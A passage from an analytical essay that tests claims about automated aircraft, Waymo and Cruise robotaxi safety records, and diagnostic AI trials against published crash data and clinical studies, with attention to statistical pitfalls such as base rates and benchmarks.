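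In its safety analysis, Boeing treated the pilots as the fallback and assumed that they would recognise the unwanted movement within seconds, counter it and, if necessary, cut the power. US accident investigators reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail without the other effects of a failed sensor. The real crews also had a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude, and until the first crash their manuals hadn't explained MCAS. Recovery was possible. A crew with the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft cut the power and landed safely the day before it crashed. But the other two crews that met the fault crashed, so the pilots were a very unreliable fallback.

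Regulators grounded the MAX until late 2020. The revised software compares the two sensors and shuts itself off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't move the tail further than the pilots can counter with the column. None of these changes needed new science. The airliner landing systems described above had compared redundant channels for decades.

### Aircraft with no pilot aboard

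In the United States, flights described as autonomous often have a person who can step in. In 2026, an aircraft operated by Joby, an air taxi company, flew 3,199 miles from California to North Carolina without control inputs from the safety pilot aboard, according to AirPro News' *Joby Aviation Completes First Autonomous US Transcontinental Flight* (2026). This is good evidence of what the system can do on an ordinary flight, but it is only one flight, and a pilot was there in case something went wrong.

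Cargo aircraft are closer to flying without that pilot. In October 2026 Reliable Robotics demonstrated a modified Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, at Albuquerque's main airport. The company says the aircraft taxied, took off and landed autonomously (Daleo, 2026, *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*). According to AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*, the FAA didn't say how long the flight lasted or whether a safety pilot was aboard, but the company had already flown a Caravan with nobody in it in 2023. Elroy Air demonstrated a remotely piloted hybrid-electric cargo aircraft in Louisiana in August under the same federal programme (AirPro News, 2026, *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted eVTOL Cargo Flight*).

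The Caravan fits the term "networked controller" much better than an airliner does. A remote pilot supervises it, answers air traffic control and remains responsible for its safety. *Reliable Robotics Pursues FAA Certification for Network-Agnostic UAS Datalink System* (Oxford, 2026) describes links through two satellite networks, with ground radio added near busy airports. Reliable Robotics reports that the FAA has accepted its certification plans and how it proposes to show compliance. This establishes what the company has to prove, but it was still submitting the proof when it made the announcement.

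China's regulator has certified the EH216-S, a small electric aircraft made by EHang that takes off vertically and carries passengers with no pilot. *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026) reports more than 5,000 safe passenger flights in the city of Hefei. Even if none had an accident, the rule of three only limits the accident rate to about one in 1,700 flights.

Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) gives a much larger figure, nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries, but doesn't separate flights with passengers from empty ones or state how many ended in an accident. If each flight lasted ten minutes (an illustrative figure), the total would be about 17,000 hours. Demonstrating the airliner target would take 3 billion hours. A regulator may reasonably accept a higher risk on a short sightseeing flight, but this record isn't enough for a comparison with airline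 safety.

EHang's descriptions of the service also vary. *EH216-S Completes Central Asia’s First Pilotless Human-Carrying eVTOL Flight* (2026) calls the aircraft "commercially operated". Two weeks later, EHang (2026) reported to investors 17 months of "routine trial operations" at two sites, a more cautious regulatory climate in China and a first point-to-point route still in internal trials. The second account is more specific and probably the better guide to how far the service has progressed.

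### Airliners with one pilot at the controls

Airliner manufacturers have proposed a smaller step, in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other sleeps. Regulators call this extended minimum-crew operations. Flying the whole trip with a single pilot might follow. In 2017, Airbus and Dassault asked European regulators to look into single-pilot flying, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Supporters argue that little happens during the cruise and that airlines need to save money and cope with pilot shortages. EU rules currently require two pilots at the controls of every commercial passenger jet.

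The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether the cruise would be as safe with one pilot as with two. The pilot flying would be alone for up to two and a half hours. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on a literature review, a survey of pilots and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators.

Someone has to notice if that pilot becomes ill. In an older experiment, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to detect subtle incapacitation, and the researchers found no instrument that could do as well. A sudden loss of pressure at 35,000 feet leaves 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask. Grogginess after waking can last 35 minutes. If the autopilot disconnects, as it did before Air France 447 crashed in 2009, the lone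 pilot has to respond immediately, with nobody to check the response.

The simulator sessions showed why that check matters. One pilot, dealing alone with a medical emergency in the cabin, chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. In the fatigue experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots average a little over two hours between them.

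Some results were more favourable. Crews dealt with an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest period as in normal flying, although the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when it started. The fatigue experiment had few participants. More importantly, manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of their planned systems, so nobody could test whether those systems would replace the missing pilot. The study concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This doesn't show that a lone pilot is less safe, but the manufacturers are asking for the change, so it is up to them to produce the evidence.

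Pilot unions, which have jobs to protect, have drawn a stronger conclusion. Francis (2025) explains in ALPA's magazine that ALPA, the largest of these unions, insists on at least two pilots on the flight deck at all times. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, doubts that anyone could ever control the added risks, which goes beyond what the study found. An ALPA speaker said that Airbus wanted one pilot to save money, according to AirlineGeeks' *ALPA Says Single-Pilot Efforts Not Finished* (2025). Rutten and colleagues, though, didn't expect the cruise proposal to save much unless regulators also allowed longer duty periods.

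The unions' newest evidence is a survey of 7,200 European airline pilots. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) reports that 76.8% had at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. Tired pilots may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower. The result is a strong argument against leaving one pilot alone, but it also suggests that today's two-pilot crews would benefit from a good alertness monitor.

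EASA now wants to see such technology in two-pilot cockpits first. This order seems right, because engineers could compare the monitor with a second pilot who is still on board. Aviation Week's *Single-Pilot Operations Are Under Increased Scrutiny* reports that Airbus has pitched FedEx a freighter version of the A321 that would start with two pilots and win approval for one over time. According to the same article, EASA's position is that nothing will change before 2027 and that fully single-pilot airline flights are much further off.

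### Which parts of the claim hold

Kurzweil was right that software could fly and land airplanes, if this means holding a course in cruise and landing on an equipped runway within wind limits, with a crew watching. Decades of airline service support that. This record does not show that the software could operate without a crew, because the crew chose when to use the automation and took over when it stopped.

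Garmin's system lands without a pilot's help, but it has a much easier standard to meet than a system that replaces the pilot. Suppose an automatic system lands safely nine times out of ten. It would save nine out of ten aircraft that would otherwise crash, but it would crash one flight in ten if it were the only pilot on every flight. Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets also has the easier standard, since it takes over only when a crash is seconds away. A buyer can therefore have good reason to install an emergency system on evidence that is far too weak to justify removing the pilot.

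## Checking the claim for cars

A robotaxi has no crew to take over when conditions get difficult, and a city street is much less orderly than the approach to an equipped runway, so the car's software has to do more of the job than an airliner's autopilot does. But a car can usually stop, which an aircraft in flight can't. One company's robotaxis have now driven far enough for a meaningful comparison with human drivers.

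### A left turn, step by step

Suppose a Waymo robotaxi has a green light and must turn left across oncoming traffic. Its cameras show the colour of the traffic light, its radar measures how fast an oncoming car is approaching, and its lidar measures that car's shape and distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The software matches the sensor readings with a stored map to work out which lane the robotaxi is in.

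Next, the software groups the readings into objects and labels each one as a car, a cyclist, a pedestrian and so on. A wrong label can cause trouble later in the sequence. For example, if the software labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, it may predict that the cyclist will arrive at walking pace, and the car may turn across the cyclist's path.

It then predicts where everyone will go. If the turn takes four seconds, an oncoming car at 40 mph will cover about 235 feet in that time. The robotaxi needs a gap longer than that, plus a margin in case the other driver speeds up to beat a yellow light. Software can handle uncertainty by assigning probabilities to several possible paths for each road user. For example, someone standing at the far kerb might stay there or step onto the crossing that the robotaxi is about to enter.

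The planning software compares possible paths for the robotaxi itself. It discards any that would lead to a collision or break a traffic rule, and scores the others on safety margin, progress and comfort. The best option may be to roll forward into the junction and wait. The controller turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The whole sequence repeats several times a second, so if the person at the kerb steps out halfway through the turn, a new plan replaces the old one.

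Other software checks that the car is still within its operating conditions. It can compare the car's location with a map of the approved area, and it can detect when fog or heavy rain is degrading the sensors. Conditions that the developers didn't think to describe are much harder to detect.

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" has to solve the same problems, but a supervising driver can correct its mistakes, while a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has to get through the junction or stop. Their crash records are hard to compare, because if the driver brakes in time, the software's error doesn't appear in the assisted car's record.

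### Waymo's crash record

The newest comparison covers 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026. Waymo produced it from the crash reports it must file with NHTSA. The company now operates in 15 US cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, so the comparison doesn't yet cover most of them.

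Waymo uses police crash records and official mileage figures for the areas where it operates to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles. Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, so it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also corrects for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Waymo counts its own crashes regardless of fault, but omits those in which nothing touched its car or the car was in a parking space.

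The counts and intervals below follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages, treating the human benchmark as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 13 | 286 | 95% | 92% to 98% |
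| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These differences are too large to be explained by chance. The biggest improvement is at junctions, where human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles and Waymo had 15, a 96% reduction. A 2025 paper by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, found the same reduction after 56.7 million miles, with an interval from 87% to 99%.

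Front-to-rear injury crashes fell much less, from 169 to 88. They make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of the human total, even though Waymo has fewer of them per mile, so a breakdown by crash type can mislead without mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crashes, which allows it to include every company that reports them but not to show who crashes less.

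### An outside check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Their preprint, *Rise of the machines*, covers crashes up to the end of 2024. They started with 1,692 federal reports from all companies testing or running highly automated cars. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, some of which weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car.

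The researchers read descriptions of the 736 remaining crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged that 78% would not have been reported. The test is subjective, but they counted every "maybe" as a yes, which makes the cars look less safe.

Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (interval 60% to 75%). Their rate of crashes with a known injury was 81% lower (interval 68% to 89%). The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, though this is based on two crashes.

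Fatal crashes are too rare for anyone to say much yet about deaths. Human drivers in the study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, about one would be expected in 50 million miles, so Waymo's record of none up to the end of 2024 proves very little. Over 271.3 million miles, about six would be expected, and Waymo could show a lower rate with 95% confidence only if it had had no more than one. The company says it hasn't driven enough miles to test deaths separately. Its 95% reduction in "serious injury or death" is mostly evidence about serious injuries, since about nine in ten of the human crashes in that category would not be fatal.

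### How much the criticisms matter

Waymo supplies both the crash reports and the mileage. NHTSA can investigate incorrect crash reports, and Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation. But no national rule requires companies to report driverless mileage, so Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's figures. Their study is therefore an independent check on the crashes and the human benchmark, but a much weaker check on the mileage.

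Matching the roads makes the most difference in San Francisco. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two comparisons have almost exactly the same injury crash rates for human drivers, with the same 32% correction applied to the IIHS figures. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the corrected IIHS figure is about 1.9. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used a wider urban area that includes Oakland.

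Waymo's method is probably fairer, but more than half of the injury crashes Waymo estimates human drivers would have had are in San Francisco, so its overall figure of an 82% reduction depends heavily on that city's benchmark. Using the IIHS figure for San Francisco would lower the reduction to about 71%. Also dropping the correction for unreported crashes everywhere would lower it to about 57%, which would still leave Waymo's cars with fewer than half as many injury crashes as human drivers.

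Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics say the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that such braking only halves rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of the total, while its own cars also do better at junctions and around pedestrians. It cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

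This largely answers the point about old cars, but not the one about drivers, because nobody has good local figures for how far sober, attentive people drive. The average also doesn't help much in judging a single crash, such as the one in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Federal investigators are looking into that crash and will need to consider what a careful driver would have done.

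Almost half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, which also makes the injury figures look better. But empty cars can't explain most of the improvement, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by the same 82% as injury crashes.

Overall, there is good evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the streets where they operated. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls them safer "on a limited scale". He doesn't think the present reporting system is good enough to monitor a large expansion. His researchers' method supports this view, because it relies on three people reading every crash description, and they can't keep doing that as the fleets grow.

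### Why Tesla and Baidu don't fit in the table

Tesla publishes how far its cars travel per collision with driver assistance switched on. These figures may help someone decide whether to use the feature, but they measure the feature and its supervising driver together, and only on roads where owners chose to switch it on. A fair test of the feature would compare similar drivers in similar cars on the same roads, with and without it.

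Federal crash counts are useful for spotting a problem, but ranking companies also requires data on mileage and driving conditions. Tesla accounts for most of the crash reports on driver-assistance systems, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) adds that the reports may be incomplete or unverified at first, and that several can describe the same crash.

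Baidu's Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, is more like Waymo's because many of its cars carry no driver. The company publishes totals for rides and distance. Comparing its safety with Waymo's would also require crash reports that use the same definitions as Waymo's, as well as the crash rate of human drivers on the Chinese streets where it operates. A crash rate would still not count failures such as the stoppage of Baidu's cars in Wuhan. A city considering either company should ask for driverless miles by district, a record of every crash with an injury or airbag deployment, and the right to have an outside group check both.

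### Situations that still defeat the cars

Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have "no script to handle", according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The driving sequence explains why roadworks, floods, police officers and crowds are difficult for them.

When a road crew closes a lane, the stored map no longer matches the street. The software has to work out whether a row of cones marks a closure or is only being stored at the roadside. The correct way round may cross a solid line into the oncoming lane, and the planning software normally discards such paths. It has to allow them sometimes or the car will get stuck, but allowing them too readily may put the car in the way of oncoming traffic.

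On a flooded road, the sensors may detect the water's surface but not its depth. A local driver can use other clues, such as a submerged kerb or a stalled car ahead. The software must either recognise those clues too or treat all standing water as deep, which would make the car stop for many harmless puddles.

When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the software has to recognise the person as an officer, interpret the gesture, work out which vehicle it is for and override a traffic light it has correctly detected. The car could drive into an emergency scene if the software ignores the officer, but software that obeyed anyone who waved would let a prankster direct traffic. After the power failed in San Francisco, many Waymo cars faced an unusual kind of junction at the same time, because the traffic lights were dark.

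Crowds make prediction much harder. With fifty people around the car, each of whom might step in several directions, the software may not find a path that it rates as safe. A human driver often creeps forward, relying on eye contact and people making room. A robotaxi can do some of this, but it usually stops when its predictions are uncertain.

Stopping protects the passengers and the people nearby, but it can endanger someone further away. Hawkins's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance in Austin in March 2026. Crash data rarely include such delays because there is no collision. In Infobae's article, Koopman similarly complains that company safety dashboards can play down rare failures and traffic jams. He's right about these omissions, but they don't make the injury figures wrong.

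### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath it. Up to then, the human driver had caused most of the harm.

Cruise's software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Clearing the lane usually makes sense after a minor side impact, so the car tried to pull over. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7 mph, before stopping again. Teoh and colleagues say the dragging likely injured her further.

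The car moved the second time because its software misidentified the situation. Pulling over would have been reasonable if the software had been right. A human driver who had just seen someone land in front of the car would almost certainly have kept it still and got out to look. If the software could not reliably identify what the car had hit, staying still was also the safer default, because a stationary car in a city lane is usually much less dangerous than a moving one with someone beneath it.

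Cruise stopped driverless operation that month, and NHTSA later acted against the company for failing to report the crash fully. The IIHS sample includes 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that people might have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023, but Teoh and colleagues had no usable mileage from which to calculate a crash rate. Even in such a rate, the accident would have counted as a single crash whether or not the car moved again, so someone had to read the description to find the error.

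### Fewer injuries and stranger errors

A robotaxi doesn't drink, text or fall asleep, and it can monitor every side of the car at once. This probably explains much of its advantage at junctions. But it can fail at things most people find easy, such as detecting that someone is trapped under the car. A fleet can therefore avoid most of the crashes people ordinarily cause and still cause a few that a person almost never would.

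The total number of crashes doesn't separate those the software avoids from the new ones it causes. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over some distance. If the software avoids 900 of these and causes 80 new ones, the total is 180, a reduction of 82%. A fleet that avoids 820 and causes no new ones has the same total. The developer of the first fleet has 80 new crashes to investigate. These may share a few causes, and every car running the same software may repeat the same errors. Waymo's recall over its cars' behaviour around school buses concerned such an error.

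Suppose, again for illustration, that a city has 500 robotaxis that each drive 40,000 miles a year, for a total of 20 million miles. At Waymo's average rates, they would have about 13 injury crashes a year, compared with 75 if people drove the same distance. If the cars also blocked an emergency vehicle once every million miles, that would happen 20 times a year without changing the crash figures. The city may well decide that 62 fewer injury crashes are worth having, but it should set a separate limit for blocked emergency vehicles and ask its fire and ambulance crews to count them.

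## Checking the claim for medical diagnosis

Diagnostic errors are harder to detect than car crashes. A missed tumour can stay hidden for two years, and an unnecessary biopsy on a healthy patient may never be counted as an error. The results of any study of diagnostic software therefore depend on how the researchers determined who was ill. Kurzweil's 2008 list included software that made diagnoses from heart traces and images of blood cells. Companies now claim their software can do much more, including the reasoning a general doctor does when a patient describes a new symptom.

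### From a scan to a decision

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use the example of software that looks for bleeding in the brain on a CT scan. The software receives the scan as a grid of numbers giving the brightness at each point. A neural network trained on a large set of labelled scans turns those numbers into a score for the probability of bleeding and highlights the suspicious region. The hospital chooses the score above which the system acts, for example by moving the scan to the top of a radiologist's list. The radiologist then looks at the scan and decides what to do. In a fully automatic version, the decision would depend on the score alone.

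Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, because the network catches more bleeds, and lowers specificity, because it flags more healthy people. The same network can therefore have many pairs of sensitivity and specificity figures. A hospital learns almost nothing from an advertised sensitivity of 98% unless the supplier also gives the specificity at the same threshold.

The program that assesses symptoms is usually a language model, which is trained on a large amount of text and answers in words. It asks the patient questions and returns a list of possible diagnoses, with the most likely first. The hospital often has no threshold it can see or adjust. How readily the model suggests cancer depends on its training and instructions, and the only way to learn its false-alarm rate is to test it on many healthy people.

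### Why most alarms in screening are false

Suppose a clinic uses software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity to screen 10,000 people, 60 of whom have cancer. The software finds 54 of the 60 cancers. It also flags 10% of the 9,940 people without cancer, which is 994 false alarms. Of the 1,048 people it flags, only 54, or about 5%, have cancer.

Better sensitivity would hardly change this. If the software found all 60 cancers, the share would rise only to 5.7%. Specificity matters far more, because nearly everyone in the room is healthy:

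| Specificity | Cancers found | False alarms | Share of flagged people who have cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54 | 994 | 5% |
| 95% | 54 | 497 | 10% |
| 98.5% | 54 | 149 | 27% |
| 99.5% | 54 | 50 | 52% |

The same software's alarms would be right much more often in a specialist clinic where half the patients have cancer. Among 10,000 patients there, the software would find 4,500 cancers and raise 500 false alarms, so 90% of its alarms would be right. The share of correct alarms in one setting therefore can't be assumed to hold in the other.

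Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The software in the example is right about 90% of the 10,000 people, while a program that reported no cancer in anyone would be right about 99.4% of them but miss every case.

### Tests on written cases

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that used several hundred hand-written rules to choose antibiotics. In a test published in 1979, they gave ten meningitis cases to MYCIN and to human prescribers, including five members of the medical faculty. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing which came from the computer. MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80 (65%), while the faculty members each received between 34 and 50 (42.5% to 62.5%). MYCIN led the best human by only two ratings, on ten cases, so the result supports only the claim that it was about as good as a specialist. Doctors never used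 MYCIN in routine care.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO took a much harder test in 2025. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system being tested starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to request all other information, question by question and test by test. One language model uses the case file to answer these requests, and another compares the final diagnosis with the published one. MAI-DxO has a single language model act as a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis while another objects to expensive tests.

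In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, identified antibiotic poisoning as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel's questions covered hand sanitiser before it ordered anything, and it reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly at about $2,400 per case, or 85.5% at about $7,200. Twenty-one British and American doctors averaged 20% at $2,963 per case. Without the panel, o3 reached 78.6% at $7,850 per case, so the panel mostly reduced the cost.

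Critics objected to the comparison with doctors. Dominic Ng, a doctor whose objections New Savanna (2025) reproduced, called it "rigged" because the participants couldn't search the web, consult colleagues or open a reference work. Nori and colleagues banned searching because the cases and their answers are online. "Rigged" is therefore too strong, but the 20% still comes from doctors working under conditions that no doctor faces in practice. The participants were also all generalists, and many of these patients would normally have gone to a specialist. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, add that the bold claims spread before any peer review.

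MAI-DxO's own score doesn't depend on how the doctors did, and it held up on the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. I think Ng's other objection, that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a trivial condition, is more serious. Most sore throats are viral, and nobody knows whether MAI-DxO would order a biopsy for each one to rule out a rare tumour. In terms of the screening example, the study measured something like sensitivity but not specificity, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false positives.

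Later studies have the same strengths and some of the same gaps. The Ann Arbor Independent's *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing* describes an April 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1 model scored 78% on journal cases and beat experienced doctors on records from real emergency patients. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the critic allenlimd points out that five of the study's six experiments used doctors' scores from earlier publications, and that the model's lead on emergency patients was clearest at triage, before orders and examinations had narrowed the possibilities. In June 2026 *Nature* published a study of MIRA, which works inside electronic health records. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* reports that MIRA got nearly 88% of diagnoses right, against 78% for a panel of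 physicians. The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* notes that the patients were simulated and existed only as text.

Written cases also leave out the patient's part in the conversation. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use a language model or their usual sources. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual sources. Someone who doesn't know that a stiff neck matters may not mention it, and may not pick the right answer when the model offers several.

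### An eye test with no doctor

In 2018, IDx-DR became the first diagnostic device that American regulators allowed to work without a doctor reading its images. It looks for retinal damage from diabetes. Clinic staff photograph both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year.

The trial behind it enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. A specialist reading centre established who had the disease, using more detailed images than the software received. The developers had to set targets in advance, at 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and the software achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. These rates are close to those in the cancer example, but about a quarter of the participants had the disease, so roughly three in four referrals were correct.

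This trial is much stronger evidence than a score on journal cases because the patients were ordinary clinic patients, most of whom did not have the eye disease being tested for, and the staff taking the photographs were not eye experts. The trial compared the software with a reference diagnosis and did not measure whether using it saved anyone's sight. About 4% of participants got no usable result, and a clinic needs somewhere to send such patients.

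### Mammograms in Sweden and Spain

The best evidence on diagnostic software comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports on Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two screening methods. In the usual method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software marked suspicious spots and gave each mammogram a risk score, which was used to assign it to one or two radiologists. The software-supported method reduced reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

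The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are found after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, which is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand that they needed to rule out an increase of more than 20%. They narrowly did so, but they did not show that the software reduces interval cancers.

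Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, with specificity at 98.5% in both groups, but interval cancers fell less than that rise might suggest. Based on the published rates and about 53,000 women in each group, screening found roughly 338 cancers with the software and 262 without it, a gain of 76. Interval cancers fell by only about 11, from 93 to 82. Some of the other 65 extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, and finding those early may help. Others might never have caused illness, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Both kinds raise sensitivity. In the software's favour, the interval cancers in its group included fewer invasive ones (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though the trial wasn't designed to test those differences.

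At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram in MASAI, whereas a Spanish trial called AITIC let software clear the low-risk ones by itself. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AITIC trial covered 31,301 women and that the software alone labelled 19,917 examinations normal. Standard double reading of the same women's mammograms found 198 cancers, or 6.3 per 1,000 women, and recalled 4.8% of the women for more tests. The partly automatic method found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. That is about 30 extra cancers and 220 extra recalls.

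Every examination went through both methods, so this is a precise comparison of what each one detects, but it leaves out cancers that both missed. Only a count of interval cancers among the 19,917 women whom the software cleared would show how many were missed, and a health service should have that count before it stops having people read most of its mammograms.

### What happened in working clinics

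Pless, Ravi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* that far fewer studies have tested language models with real patient information than on written or simulated cases. The largest trial so far took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. A tool called AI Consult sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which checks them in the background and raises a red alert if something looks wrong or harmful.

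*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team from Penda and OpenAI, found that clinical officers with an AI decision support tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Time. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients did better. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it.

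In the raw figures, officers without the tool did slightly better. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may therefore have a modest benefit, but the trial doesn't demonstrate one.

Its other results help explain why fewer errors brought no clear gain for patients. Expert reviewers were considerably more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. They also examined 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only a fifth of these cases and ignored it in almost a quarter. The reviewers thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.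 Treatment failed for only one patient in 50 anyway, so much of the good advice must have gone to people who would have recovered without it.

One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had prompted her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. There is no reason to doubt her account, but a trial of this size can miss the effect of such cases even if they are fairly common. GPT-4o was also an old model by the time the results appeared. It scored 49.3% on Microsoft's journal cases, where o3 scored 78.6%, so a newer model might do better in Nairobi too, though this would have to be tested in a new trial.

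*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE in Boston, where it interviewed 100 patients by text before urgent care appointments. A doctor watched each conversation live and could stop it, but never needed to. That is reassuring, but by the rule of three it only shows that fewer than about 3% of such conversations would need stopping. The study excluded emergencies, mental health problems, pregnant patients and people whose main language wasn't English.

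AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Assessors who didn't know which lists were AMIE's rated them about the same as the doctors', while the doctors' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective. The doctors could read AMIE's conversation and suggestions before seeing the patient, so their answers weren't independent of AMIE's. The study also had no comparison group of patients without AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's care.

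Certification doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy either. In a randomised trial, Prof. Valmed, a language model cleared for diagnosis in the EU, made work on rheumatic diseases faster but no more accurate (MedPage Today, *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?*, September 2026).

### Why accuracy falls in a new hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment delays of even a few hours matter. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, built an alert based on a sepsis risk score calculated from each patient's record, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported that the score was higher for a patient with sepsis than for one without it 76% to 83% of the time.

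In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a check of the alert on 38,455 stays at their hospital. The figure there was 63%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At the threshold the hospital used, the alert missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and still went off in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one with sepsis.

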